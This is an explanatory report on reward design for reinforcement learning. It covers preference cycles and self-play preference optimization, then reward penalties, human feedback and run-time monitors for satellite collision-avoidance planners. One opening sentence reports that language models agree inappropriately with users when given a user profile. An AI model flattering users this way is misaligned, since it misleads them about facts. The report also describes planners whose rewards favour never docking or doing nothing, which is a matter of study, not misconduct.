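If the 60 and 40 percent are separate groups with firm preferences, giving everyone A satisfies 60 percent of people. Choosing at random in the same proportions satisfies only 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because many people get the answer the other group prefers. Finding out what each person wants could satisfy everyone, but tailoring answers this way can backfire when people disagree about facts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement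 by about 7 percentage points across 14 language models. Personalization also can't settle a decision that people have to share, such as whether one satellite should maneuver.

### Preferences that go in circles

Suppose three equally large groups of people rank three answers. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

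No reward model can fit such a cycle. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. If noise puts one of them slightly ahead, a policy trained without a KL penalty will always give that answer, even though two-thirds of people prefer one of the others to it.

Swamy and colleagues replace the reward model with a game between two policies. Each policy produces an answer, and the one that people would prefer wins. The goal is a *minimax winner*, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. In this example, the minimax winner gives each answer a third of the time. Against a policy that always gives A, it wins two-thirds of the time when it gives C, one-third when it gives B, and half when it also gives A. Its average win rate is therefore one-half, and the same is true against policies that always give B or C.

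Training two policies against each other is often unstable. Because the game is symmetrical, Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy can play against itself. Their method, self-play preference optimization (SPO), repeats three steps:

1. The policy produces several attempts at the task.
2. A judge, usually a model trained to predict people's choices, compares every pair.
3. RL adjusts the policy, using the share of comparisons that each attempt won as its reward.

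The reward therefore depends on what else the policy does. If it gives A too often, C wins more comparisons and earns more reward, which pushes the policy back toward a mixture. The policies can keep shifting during training, but their average approaches the minimax winner. In simulated control tasks with cyclic preferences, SPO consistently found the minimax winner, while the method with a reward model always settled on a single behavior. The researchers generated these preferences by combining artificial groups, so the tests don't show how often cycles matter with real people.

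SPO solves the problem of cyclic preferences, but it doesn't protect minorities in general. When 60 percent of people prefer A to B and there is no third answer, the minimax winner always gives A, as does a policy trained against a reward model without a KL penalty.

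## How are spacecraft collision avoidance decisions made, and what rewards do automated planners use?

For most satellites, a person decides whether to make an avoidance maneuver. The decision depends heavily on the probability of collision (Pc), an estimate that changes as new tracking data arrive. Several research groups have trained RL planners to make the decision instead. The planners' automatic rewards subtract points for collision risk, fuel use and, in some cases, leaving the planned orbit. The relative sizes of these penalties determine how a planner trades off safety, fuel and the mission, and some of the published ratios are hard to defend.

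### From tracking to burn

The US Space Surveillance Network tracks objects in orbit with radar and optical sensors, and software projects their paths. This screening looks seven to ten days ahead, according to *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues, 2025). When it finds a conjunction, the operator receives a conjunction data message with the time of closest approach, the predicted positions and velocities of both objects, and the uncertainty in those predictions. An updated message follows about every eight hours.

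Most collision warning messages need no action. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (Luna, Ortiz Couder and Vargas-Acosta, 2026) reports that a satellite in low Earth orbit may receive hundreds a week, but automatic filters leave only about two for a person to assess. The European Space Agency (ESA) averages about one avoidance maneuver per satellite per year.

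The usual threshold for acting is a collision probability (Pc) of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100,000 if the spacecraft carries a crew. Crossing it doesn't automatically lead to a burn. At ESA, it typically prompts several teams to start preparing one, as Oktenli (2026) notes in the opinion article *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*. Analysts assess the risk, and planners look for a burn that creates enough separation without using much fuel. Operators then check the plan against the mission's needs and send the commands to the satellite.

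If the other object is an active satellite, its operator may be planning a maneuver too. No formal rule determines who has to move, and operators often settle it by email. In 2019, ESA moved its Aeolus satellite out of the way of a SpaceX Starlink satellite after communication with SpaceX broke down. According to SpaceNews, SpaceX gave several causes, including a holiday weekend, and agreed with ESA that individual emails wouldn't work as traffic grew.

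Operators often wait for the latest data, although a later burn takes more fuel. In the maneuver that Ferrara and colleagues model, the satellite climbs to a slightly higher orbit, where each lap takes longer. It gradually falls behind its original schedule, then returns to its old orbit. To build up a total delay of D seconds over n laps, the satellite has to take D/n seconds longer on each lap. Doubling the number of laps halves the extra time needed per lap and, for changes this small, uses about half the fuel.

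### Why the same Pc can call for different actions

Pc depends on how close the objects should pass and on how uncertain that prediction is. Ferrara and colleagues use an approximation that, if the uncertainty is the same in every direction, simplifies to

Pc ≈ R²/(2σ²) × exp(-d²/(2σ²)).

Here R is the combined radius of the two objects, d is the predicted miss distance and σ is the standard deviation of the error in their relative position. The table shows the result for R = 10 meters and d = 500 meters.

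| Uncertainty (σ) | Pc |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 2 in 100 million |
| 131 m | 2 in 1 million |
| 500 m | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| 5,000 m | 2 in 1 million |

The second and fourth rows have the same Pc but describe different situations. When σ is 131 meters, the operator knows fairly well where both objects will be, and the prediction would have to be wrong by almost four standard deviations for them to collide. When σ is 5,000 meters, Pc is low only because their positions are so uncertain. If better tracking reduced σ to 500 meters and the predicted miss distance stayed the same, Pc would rise about sixtyfold and cross the usual threshold. The operator can reasonably ignore the conjunction with the smaller σ but should ask for more tracking of the other.

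Oktenli lists other reasons why two conjunctions with the same Pc may need different responses. The tracking data may be old. One of the spacecraft may carry a crew, which makes a collision far worse. The satellite may have little fuel left, so each burn uses more of its remaining life. The other spacecraft may also be able to maneuver, with too little time to coordinate. If both operators act alone, one maneuver can undo the other.

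A burn also interrupts the satellite's work and changes its future conjunctions. Other operators' forecasts are wrong until they receive the new path. De Selding reports in *SpaceX* that some operators give wrong positions for their satellites or none at all, so others can't always rely on the information they share.

Oktenli concludes that a collision probability (Pc) above the threshold shouldn't by itself authorize a maneuver. He thinks operators should decide in advance which maneuvers a system may make alone, and allow it fewer when the data are old or the models disagree. He doesn't want a person to approve every small correction, because requiring that could be dangerous in a large fleet.

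### Two hundred thousand maneuvers in six months

Starlink already automates many of its maneuvers. SpaceX (2026) reported to the US Federal Communications Commission in July that its satellites made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers from December 2025 through May 2026, or about one every 76 seconds. According to Oktenli, SpaceX maneuvers when Pc exceeds 3 in 10 million, and also uses criteria for miss distance. Its Pc threshold is more than 300 times lower than the usual 1 in 10,000.

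The total was 39 percent higher than in the previous six months, when Starlink made 148,696 maneuvers, according to Space.com's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. Such counts are a poor measure of how dangerous space has become, because they also depend on the threshold for maneuvering. De Selding makes this point in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, which covers a period in 2025 when the count rose but SpaceX had also lowered its threshold.

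Like the weights in the satellite example, a threshold implies a judgment about how bad a collision is compared with a maneuver. If a maneuver removes all the risk, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 implies that a collision is as bad as 10,000 maneuvers, and a threshold of 3 in 10 million implies that it is as bad as about 3.3 million. Both can be sensible, because maneuvering burdens some operators much less than others.

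Thresholds also vary widely in geostationary orbit, where satellites stay above the same part of Earth. An older SpaceNews report gives a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 billion, depending on the operator. A planner trained with one fixed set of penalties therefore can't suit every operator.

### How analysts at five organizations decide

In *Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations*, Ravi, Frueh and colleagues (2025) studied how analysts use this kind of information. They recruited one analyst each from ESA, the German Aerospace Center (DLR), the Korea Aerospace Research Institute, and the companies GMV and HawkEye 360. All five analysts received data on the same 30 high-risk conjunctions. For each conjunction, they decided whether to maneuver, explained why, and identified the features that had mattered most.

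The researchers turned each analyst's answers into a separate formula. The formula scales each feature by how critical its value is, multiplies it by the weight the analyst gave it, and adds up the results to reach a decision. Some of the analysts' reasons needed extra rules. For example, an analyst might decline to maneuver for a high-risk conjunction because plenty of time remained before the closest approach. Analysts also mentioned unreliable trends in the data, so the researchers added features to measure them.

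Ravi and colleagues then tested how well the formulas reproduced the analysts' decisions. They also took a neural network originally trained on 200 decisions by DLR analysts and retrained it using the features that mattered most in the new study.

Analysts therefore consider more than the probability of collision (Pc), even among high-risk conjunctions. But with only one analyst per organization, a difference between two analysts could reflect personal judgment rather than their employers' policies. The models only imitate decisions, so they don't supply a reward for an RL planner.

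### Penalties with thresholds

*Spacecraft Autonomous Decision-Planning for Collision Avoidance* (Bourriez, Loizeau and Abdin, 2023) presents a planner that receives noisy measurements of the debris and uses a neural network with a memory of earlier measurements. Its reward has a threshold for each aim. The planner loses points when the probability of collision (Pc) exceeds 1 in 10,000, for using fuel, with a threshold of 10 units, and for changing any of five numbers that describe the satellite's orbit.

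Bourriez and colleagues say the planner performed well, citing curves of training loss and average reward. A falling loss means the network is getting better at predicting its future reward, but it doesn't measure how many collisions the planner avoids or how much fuel it uses.

Abdin's later work with Georges gives the exact penalties for a similar reward. In *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Orbital Collision Avoidance in Partially Observable Environments* (Georges and Abdin, 2026), a quantity x with threshold τ has the penalty

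x/τ, if x is at most τ, and

1 + 9(x/τ - 1), if x is greater than τ.

The penalty is therefore 1 at the threshold and 10 at twice the threshold. The total reward subtracts the penalties for risk, fuel and changes to the orbit. The table shows which amounts have equal penalties. It gives fuel as the total change in speed, and the orbit as its semi-major axis, which is the radius if the orbit is circular.

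| Penalty | Collision risk | Total change in speed | Change in semi-major axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 m/s | 100 m |
| 10 | 2 in 10,000 | 20 m/s | 200 m |
| 82 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 m/s | 1 km |

At any one step, a 1-in-1,000 risk of collision is therefore no worse than an orbit that is 1 kilometer too high. Few operators would accept ten times the usual risk threshold to avoid a small, temporary change of orbit.

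The penalties for fuel and orbit also differ greatly in size. In low Earth orbit, a burn of 1 m/s in the direction of flight changes the semi-major axis by about 1.9 kilometers. The planner loses 0.1 points for the fuel and about 160 for the change of orbit. Together, the two thresholds make fuel almost irrelevant for this kind of burn, although each looks reasonable on its own.

The fuel penalty also depends on when the planner burns fuel, because the penalty at each step counts all the fuel used so far. Without discounting, a burn of 1 m/s adds 90 points to the total penalty if 900 steps remain but only 10 if 100 steps remain. The penalty therefore favors waiting, even though an early burn can avoid a collision with less fuel.

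By default, Georges and Abdin also replace Pc with the risk measure exp(-m²/2), where m is the predicted miss distance in standard deviations. They do this because Pc barely changes with distance when the objects are far apart, which gives the planner little to learn from. When the predicted miss distance and its standard deviation are both 500 meters, the new measure is 0.61, while Pc is about 1.2 in 10,000. The reward still uses a threshold of 1 in 10,000, so the penalty is about 55,000 instead of 3.

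In training, the choice of risk measure made little difference. Average fuel cost was 1.38 with the replacement and 1.40 with an estimate of Pc. This may be because every training conjunction required a maneuver anyway, since the debris would otherwise have passed within 50 meters.

### Tests in which doing nothing is always wrong

Georges and Abdin compared two planners, one that uses only the latest measurement and one that can also use earlier ones. They tested both on 384 new conjunctions at each of five levels of tracking quality. Both planners kept the estimated probability of collision below 1 in 10,000 every time. With medium-quality tracking, the planner with a memory used 6 percent less fuel. With the worst tracking, it used 2 percent more, perhaps because there was too little information to combine.

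These results show that using earlier measurements can save fuel once a maneuver is necessary. They don't show whether either planner can identify when no maneuver is needed, because the new conjunctions, like the earlier ones, all required one. A planner that always fired the thruster could have passed the safety test. In practice, most conjunctions need no action. Only 3 percent of the 11,155 conjunctions in an ESA dataset used by Ferrara and colleagues were high-risk.

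The planners also left very wide margins, passing the debris at average distances of 11 to 15 kilometers. Whether that is excessive depends on the uncertainty, but no test conjunction included a reason to accept a smaller margin and not maneuver.

### One weight for fuel and risk

Ferrara and colleagues use a simpler formula. Their planner decides at each step whether to maneuver now or wait, and it learns to minimize

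η × fuel cost + (1 - η) × risk cost.

The weight η lies between 0 and 1. The risk cost is 1 if the final Pc is above the threshold, and -1 otherwise, so a Pc just above the threshold gets the same risk cost as a 1-in-10 chance of collision. There is no penalty for leaving the planned orbit, because the researchers assume the satellite can be away from it for long periods. That assumption may suit a spare satellite but not one with a strict observation schedule.

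The planner was trained with REINFORCE and η = 0.25, then compared with a rule that delays the decision until 24 hours before the closest approach. The last column of the table is approximate because it is calculated by dividing total fuel by fuel per maneuver.

| Conjunctions | Policy | Total fuel | Fuel per maneuver | Implied number of maneuvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Trained planner | 0.7 kg | 2.2 g | 320 |
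| Synthetic | 24-hour rule | 1.1 kg | 4.7 g | 230 |
| Historical | Trained planner | 0.7 kg | 3.1 g | 230 |
| Historical | 24-hour rule | 0.6 kg | 4.7 g | 130 |

The trained planner made smaller burns, but more of them. This reduced total fuel use on synthetic conjunctions but increased it on historical ones. The fuel used per maneuver, which Ferrara and colleagues emphasize, can therefore be misleading. Every burn uses fuel, including those for threats that would have disappeared with better data.

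In tests with other values of η, the researchers report that the trained planner moved the spacecraft less often than the 24-hour rule when the risk was high and more often when it was low. The planner's effect on safety is therefore less clear than the paper's summary suggests, which says that it controlled risk at least as well as the rule.

The planner behaved much the same for all values of η from 0 to 0.5, so an operator who raised η from 0.1 to 0.5 to save fuel would have seen little change. At 0.8 and 0.9 it used far less fuel, and at 1 it never maneuvered because risk no longer counted.

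Even with no fuel penalty in the reward (η = 0), the planner used less fuel than the 24-hour rule on synthetic conjunctions, probably because it was allowed to burn earlier.

### A reward for keeping away

Luna and colleagues trained a planner with PPO for satellites in geostationary orbit. At every step, the planner earns points for the satellite's survival, its distance from the debris and its predicted miss distance. It loses points for burns, especially large ones. The researchers compared it with a planner that makes a classical avoidance burn, a set of rules, another RL method called DQN, and a satellite that never moves. They tested each on 1,000 simulated conjunctions.

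| Policy | Collisions avoided | Average fuel | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 97.5% | 254 kg | 34.7 million |
| DQN | 38.0% | 46 kg | -47,400 |
| Classical burn | 27.5% | 4 kg | 10.0 million |
| Rules | 20.7% | 138 kg | 7.35 million |
| No action | 0% | 0 kg | 387,000 |

The PPO planner avoided by far the most collisions, but used about 60 times as much fuel as the classical planner. Luna and colleagues blame a reward that put too much emphasis on avoiding collisions. Their breakdown of the return supports this. The PPO planner earned about 34.8 million points for distance and lost only about 54,000 for its burns.

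But the reward didn't rank the policies correctly by safety either. The satellite that never moved was hit in all 1,000 tests yet had a positive average return, while DQN avoided 380 collisions and had a negative average return. The inactive satellite earned points for its distance from the debris until it was hit, and DQN lost points for its burns. Several published rewards for self-driving cars had a similar flaw.

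The tests also allowed very little warning, since the simulation advances one second at a time and the inactive satellite was hit after an average of 64 steps. A satellite with a minute to avoid a collision needs a much larger burn than one with several days. The PPO planner changed the satellite's speed by an average of 888 m/s. Avoiding debris and returning to the original orbit normally takes maneuvers of around 1 m/s, according to *On-orbit Servicing for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance With Autonomous Decision Making* (Patnala and Abdin, 2024).

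The planner also had the exact position of every object, so its success rate is weak evidence of how it would compare with operators, who have uncertain data but days to use it. Luna and colleagues cite an earlier PPO planner by Kazemi and colleagues (2024) that planned over eight days and achieved lower risk with less fuel than simpler methods.

### When the satellite needs a tow

Patnala and Abdin simulated a servicing spacecraft that docks with an endangered satellite, moves it out of the way and then returns it to its orbit. To account for docking, they extended the reward from Bourriez and colleagues with penalties for the distance and relative speed between the two spacecraft. They also raised the fuel threshold from 10 units to 500.

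Training the planner from random burns produced a plan that changed the servicer's speed by a total of about 4 m/s but took about 30 orbits to dock. At that altitude, this is about two days, roughly the entire warning time. Starting instead from a standard solution for traveling between two points in orbit produced a plan that docked in about one orbit, but with a total speed change of about 96 m/s.

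Patnala and Abdin preferred the faster plan because real docking takes hours and the servicer has to arrive in time to help. None of the reward's five penalties measures whether it arrives in time. The distance penalty may encourage the servicer to approach sooner, but it doesn't distinguish between docking an hour before the collision and docking an hour after it.

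## What could human feedback add to spacecraft collision avoidance, and has it been tried?

Human feedback could help planners weigh collision risk against fuel use and the needs of the mission, a tradeoff that many of their automatic rewards handle badly. But no published study appears to have trained a collision avoidance policy on human feedback.

In *Space tech*, a newsletter for investors, Science News journalist Aaron Tremper makes a broader case for "human-assisted systems", in which AI does the heavy computation while experts on the ground guide it and make the final decisions. The newsletter doesn't mention RLHF or collision avoidance. In *AI is not ready to fly solo in space* (2026), Tremper likewise says that AI isn't yet intelligent enough to handle the unknowns of space travel. An operator could keep people in charge of decisions without training a system on their judgments,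 or do the reverse.

To train a planner on human feedback, operators would compare pairs of simulated plans for the same conjunction. A reward model fitted to their choices would supply the reward, so nobody would have to specify how much fuel an hour of lost observations is worth.

Human feedback is more useful when the reward formula leaves something out than when its weights are odd. Operators' choices would probably reveal some of the stranger weights in published planners, but a designer can find those with a few lines of arithmetic.

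### What an operator's choice reveals

In the satellite example, burning early has an expected return of -1 and waiting has an expected return of -0.6. Suppose an operator looks at both plans and still chooses to burn early. If that choice is sound, waiting must have some cost c that the formula omits:

-0.6 - c < -1, so c > 0.4.

The missing cost might be keeping staff on call overnight, or leaving an observation unscheduled until the question is settled.

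One choice gives only a lower limit on c. To find an upper limit, the designer can raise the penalty for the early burn. If the operator still burns early at a penalty of 1.2 but waits at 1.6, c lies between 0.6 and 1. Each further question can halve that range, so five more would narrow it to a width of about 0.01.

Real operators aren't that consistent, so the designer would look for the fuel cost at which they choose each plan half the time. If that fuel cost is 1.4, c is 0.8. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this estimate of c doesn't depend on how noisy the choices are. Measuring c against a known fuel cost also fixes its scale, which comparisons alone can't do.

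The designer also needs to know why the operator dislikes waiting, because different reasons lead to different choices in other situations. The table shows three reasons for burning early when the threat has a 20 percent chance of being real, and what each implies when the chance is 10 percent. Burning early carries a penalty of 1 in every case.

| Operator's reason | Expected cost of waiting at 20% | Expected cost of waiting at 10% | Choice at 10% |
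|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting always costs an extra 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | Burn early |
| Late burns fail 4% of the time | 1.4 | 0.7 | Wait |
| The real chance is twice the stated one | 1.2 | 0.6 | Wait |

A reward model that learned only from conjunctions with a 20 percent chance couldn't distinguish these reasons. Adding conjunctions with a 10 percent chance would separate the first reason from the other two. The designer could ask the operator which of those two applied.

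The last two reasons are also beliefs about facts, so they belong in the simulator, where new evidence can correct them. If the reward model learns them as a penalty for waiting, the planner will keep choosing early burns even after the thrusters or the tracking improve.

### Precedents from aviation

Aircraft collision avoidance involves a similar trade-off. A system that warns pilots more often can prevent more collisions, but pilots may stop trusting it if it raises too many false alarms. In 2015, Lepird, Owen and Kochenderfer published a method for setting such trade-offs from experts' preferences and applied it to an aircraft collision avoidance system. The method treats the weight of each aim as uncertain and updates the estimates as experts answer questions.

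This is a narrower task than learning a reward from scratch, because engineers have already chosen and measured the aims, and it may suit satellites for that reason. If a reward is a weighted sum of collision risk, fuel, lost observing time and distance from the planned orbit, only three ratios between the weights are unknown. Estimating them should take far fewer comparisons than training a neural network. But the method can't reveal an aim that nobody thought to measure, such as keeping staff off night shifts.

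In 2023, Bewley and colleagues proposed a method closer to RLHF to capture how fast-jet pilots handle their aircraft. A judge compares simulated flights, and the system learns a *reward tree*, a set of readable rules that sorts behavior into groups and gives each group a score. RL then trains a policy on those scores. An engineer can trace a low score to the rule that produced it, which is much harder with a neural network.

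The reward trees performed competitively with neural reward models in experiments. But the comparisons came from simulated judges, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with real pilots, whose choices are inconsistent.

Both precedents suggest the method is promising, but they provide little evidence about whether satellite operators could supply good comparisons. A pilot can recognize clumsy handling by watching a simulated flight, but an avoidance plan unfolds over hours or days, and its quality depends mostly on things nobody can see.

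### Judging a plan before the outcome

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2024) points out that operators can't see what a satellite does and have to rely on the data it sends down. An animation wouldn't help much, because a few hundred meters can separate an acceptable plan from a dangerous one, and that distance is invisible on a picture of an orbit thousands of kilometers across.

Operators would therefore need to compare summaries of each plan's risk, fuel use and effect on the mission. According to Mediasat's *Starlink satellites dodged collisions over 207,000 times in six months* (2026), Oktenli wants collision alerts to include, besides a probability, the age of the observations, the model used, the uncertainty in each object's position and velocity, and any assumptions. The same information would be useful in comparisons. If the summaries don't show how old the tracking data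 are, operators can't prefer more cautious plans when the data are old, and the reward model can't learn that preference.

Showing operators how each plan turned out could actually make their feedback worse. Suppose they watch simulated runs to the end and compare burning early with never burning. Four times out of five the threat clears, so the early burn looks like a waste of fuel and they choose never burning. If the reward model gives each plan a single score, the Bradley-Terry model will put never burning ahead by

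ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39,

even though its expected return is -20, compared with -1 for burning early.

A reward model that scores each outcome separately would avoid this mistake, but it would learn only that an unanswered threat is worse than a burn, not how much worse. Operators should therefore see the probabilities and choose between plans before they learn the outcome. This is how they make real decisions, but it requires them to judge consistently how much worse a risk of 1 in 10,000 is than one of 1 in 100,000.

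### Few experts and almost no collisions

The time required from experts may be manageable. If an analyst needed three minutes to compare two avoidance plans, making 900 comparisons, the number used to train the simulated backflip, would take 45 hours.

A harder problem is that each organization has few analysts. Individual quirks partly cancel out across thousands of comparisons from dozens of people. A reward model trained on comparisons from only one or two analysts may learn their personal habits as if they were the organization's policy. Pooling analysts from different organizations would supply more data, but those organizations may want different things, since they use different maneuver thresholds.

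Dangerous conjunctions are rare too. *CAMmary* (2025), a review of methods for designing avoidance maneuvers, describes two early RL planners trained with artificial debris, placed so that the satellite would have several close encounters within the planning period. The review calls this unrealistic but essential to justify using RL. In one study, the uncertainty about each object's position also stayed constant, so the planner could not learn when it is worth waiting for better tracking data.

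Human feedback avoids part of this problem, because an operator can reject a risky plan without seeing a collision. But preferences learned in an artificially crowded sky may not carry over to normal operations, where most warnings need no action. Designers would have to include many routine close approaches in the comparisons, and analysts would have to spend some of their limited time judging them.

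It would also take too long to check the finished planner by counting collisions. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of collision per conjunction is below 1 in 10,000, an operator would need to see about 30,000 conjunctions without a collision. An operator with 30 satellites, each facing one serious conjunction a year, would need 1,000 years to see that many. Evidence of safety would have to come mostly from simulation, whether or not the reward came from human feedback.

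### Inherited caution

Operators waste a little fuel if they maneuver too early, but may have to explain the loss of a satellite if they wait too long. This gives them a personal reason to maneuver early, even when their organization would be better off waiting. A reward model trained on their choices learns this preference, whether or not the caution is justified.

If c in the satellite example is only fear of blame, burning early wastes 0.4 points per warning. That hardly matters for a satellite that maneuvers once a year, but it matters more in a constellation of thousands. According to Mediasat's summary, Oktenli warns that one satellite's maneuver could change the predictions for others and set off a cascade of new close approaches.

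Automatic rewards can also make a system too cautious. Chip.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja „śni” o dokowaniu na orbicie* (2026) describes a Stanford system that learns to dock with the International Space Station by predicting the results of possible moves. It docked in 53 percent of simulated tests, compared with 29 percent for ordinary RL. It struggled most near the end of the approach, mainly because the penalty for collision risk was too strict.

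The Stanford researchers plan to correct the penalty, which they can do by editing the code. If a neural reward model had caused the same excess caution, they would first have to find which comparisons led to it, then collect better ones. A reward tree or a short list of weights would make this easier.

### Proving that it works

Spacecraft controllers usually need a mathematical proof that they work correctly, not just a good record in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space* (Winget, 2025) reports that a team at the US Naval Research Laboratory carried out the first RL control of a free-flying robot in space on May 27, 2025. But Stewart, a researcher at the laboratory, says in GovCIO Media's *NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space* that there are no good ways to prove mathematically that RL algorithms work correctly.

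Stewart adds that RL algorithms often need more memory and processing power than spacecraft have. This is less of a problem for small policies. In *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026) trained a docking controller with 75,273 parameters, which would take up about 300 kilobytes at four bytes each. RLHF needn't make the policy larger, because the reward model can stay on the ground after training.

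But RLHF makes the proof harder, because a reviewer also has to ask who compared the plans, what they saw, and how the reward model scores plans unlike any they judged.

### Hard constraints

Some of the trade-offs might not need human comparisons if designers replaced penalties with limits. Arora and colleagues did this in simulation for a spacecraft that docks with others to refuel them. The spacecraft had to obey 17 limits, including staying inside a cone-shaped approach corridor and slowing down as it got closer. When it broke a limit during training, the program could end the run early, with a probability that depended on how badly it had broken the limit. This discouraged violations because the spacecraft lost the chance to earn more reward.

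The trained RL policy docked in 78.7 percent of runs on average, with wide variation. A conventional controller docked every time but broke limits on 33.1 percent of steps, and its overall violation rate was three times the RL policy's. Which is better depends on how many failed dockings a mission would accept in return for fewer violations, and the 17 limits don't specify that.

Olivares-Mendez (2026), in *SCoCaT*, explains why ending runs early can discourage a spacecraft from finishing its task. Suppose it earns 0.5 per step for hovering safely nearby and 1 per step at the docking port, where it has a 5 percent chance per step of breaking a limit and ending the run. With γ = 0.99, hovering forever is worth

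0.5 / (1 - 0.99) = 50,

while staying at the port is worth only

1 / (1 - 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 17.

The spacecraft therefore does best by never docking. *SCoCaT* adds a separate signal that rewards success at every step, and a separate network to estimate future success. More runs then finished the task while staying within the safety limits.

Collision avoidance is easier in this respect, because the satellite is supposed to stay away from the other object. A similar problem could still arise when the satellite has to return to a crowded orbit, since a planner that keeps too wide a margin from the limits might leave it in the wrong place.

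### A monitor that can overrule the planner

*Run-time assurance* checks the policy's commands during operation without changing the policy itself. According to AFRL, a monitor detects commands predicted to cause a safety violation and changes or replaces them before they take effect. The monitor can be much simpler than the neural network it checks, so it is easier to test and perhaps to prove correct.

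The monitor could calculate the orbit that a proposed burn would produce and compare it with the predicted paths of all tracked objects. If the burn would raise any collision risk above a limit, the monitor would block it and choose a backup plan. This would stop a planner from avoiding one object by moving into the path of another, even if its reward didn't account for the second object.

A safe backup can be hard to find because a satellite on course for a possible collision can't make itself safe by doing nothing. If the monitor only blocks a bad burn, the satellite still faces the original risk. The monitor must therefore have another burn ready and step in while there is still time to carry it out. Its calculations also depend on the same uncertain tracking data as the planner's.

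Even with a monitor, the system would have to choose among safe plans. A reward model trained on operators' choices could guide that decision, and the monitor could limit the harm from the model's mistakes.

The US Air Force already combines RL with monitors and human input, though for a different purpose. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025) describes the STARS program, which joins RL control of several satellites, run-time assurance and interfaces for human operators in one test system. According to AFRL's *STARS* page, the interfaces let operators delegate control "with preferences". An operator's preferences could thus guide a mission without becoming part of the reward that trained the controller.

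### Approving a burn is different from training

Tremper's human-assisted systems leave the final decision to people. For a satellite, this could mean that the planner proposes each burn and an operator approves or rejects it. This oversight during operation can prevent a bad maneuver, but the planner will propose the same maneuver again unless someone uses the rejection to retrain it.

RLHF can improve every future proposal, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a particular burn. An operator who wants that power would also need a separate way to block burns.

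Records of approvals could become training data, but they would be less informative than comparisons. An approval shows that a plan was good enough, but not whether the operator would have preferred another. The records would also include only plans that the planner proposed, so if it never proposed waiting, collecting more approvals would not show what operators think of waiting.

Human approval is more practical for some fleets than others. ESA averages about one maneuver per satellite per year, so people have plenty of time to check each one. At five minutes each, reviewing Starlink's 207,152 maneuvers in six months would take about 17,000 hours, or the full-time work of around 17 people. A large company could afford that, but the reviewers would have to work in shifts around the clock and would spend nearly all their time approving routine burns.

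Requiring human approval also removes one reason for automating the decision. Luna and colleagues explain that Bourriez and colleagues wanted satellites to decide without commands from the ground so they could respond faster. Training on human feedback and Oktenli's compromise of approving some kinds of maneuver in advance are both compatible with that goal, because people give their judgments before the satellite needs them.

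### A neural network steers a satellite

RL has controlled a satellite in orbit, though not to avoid a collision. In July, AFRL (2026) announced that a neural network trained with RL had controlled the orientation of a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard cube-shaped units. The laboratory trained the network and tested it in simulation and on the ground before sending it to the satellite. AFRL says that within a single orbit, and without human intervention, the network turned the satellite precisely to its objective and avoided hazardous conditions.

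The flight shows that a policy trained with RL can run a critical function on a real spacecraft. But it is much easier to write a formula for turning a satellite than for deciding whether to change its orbit, because a program can measure how far the satellite is pointing from the desired direction. AFRL's announcement gives no accuracy figures and doesn't mention human feedback.

The flight also tested two safety systems. A watchdog looks for unfamiliar situations in which a backup should take over, and a run-time assurance system steps in when the satellite approaches a safety limit. Both ran in "shadow mode", recording how they would have responded without controlling the satellite, so the test didn't show that they could rescue a satellite from a bad command.

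Shadow mode would also be an inexpensive way to try human feedback in collision avoidance. A planner trained on operators' comparisons could receive the same warnings as the operators and record what it would do, while the operators made the real decisions. When they disagreed, analysts could compare the two plans and add their choice to the training data. This would put no satellite at risk, but it would mainly measure how well the planner agrees with the people who trained it, so a planner that had learned their excessive caution would still pass.
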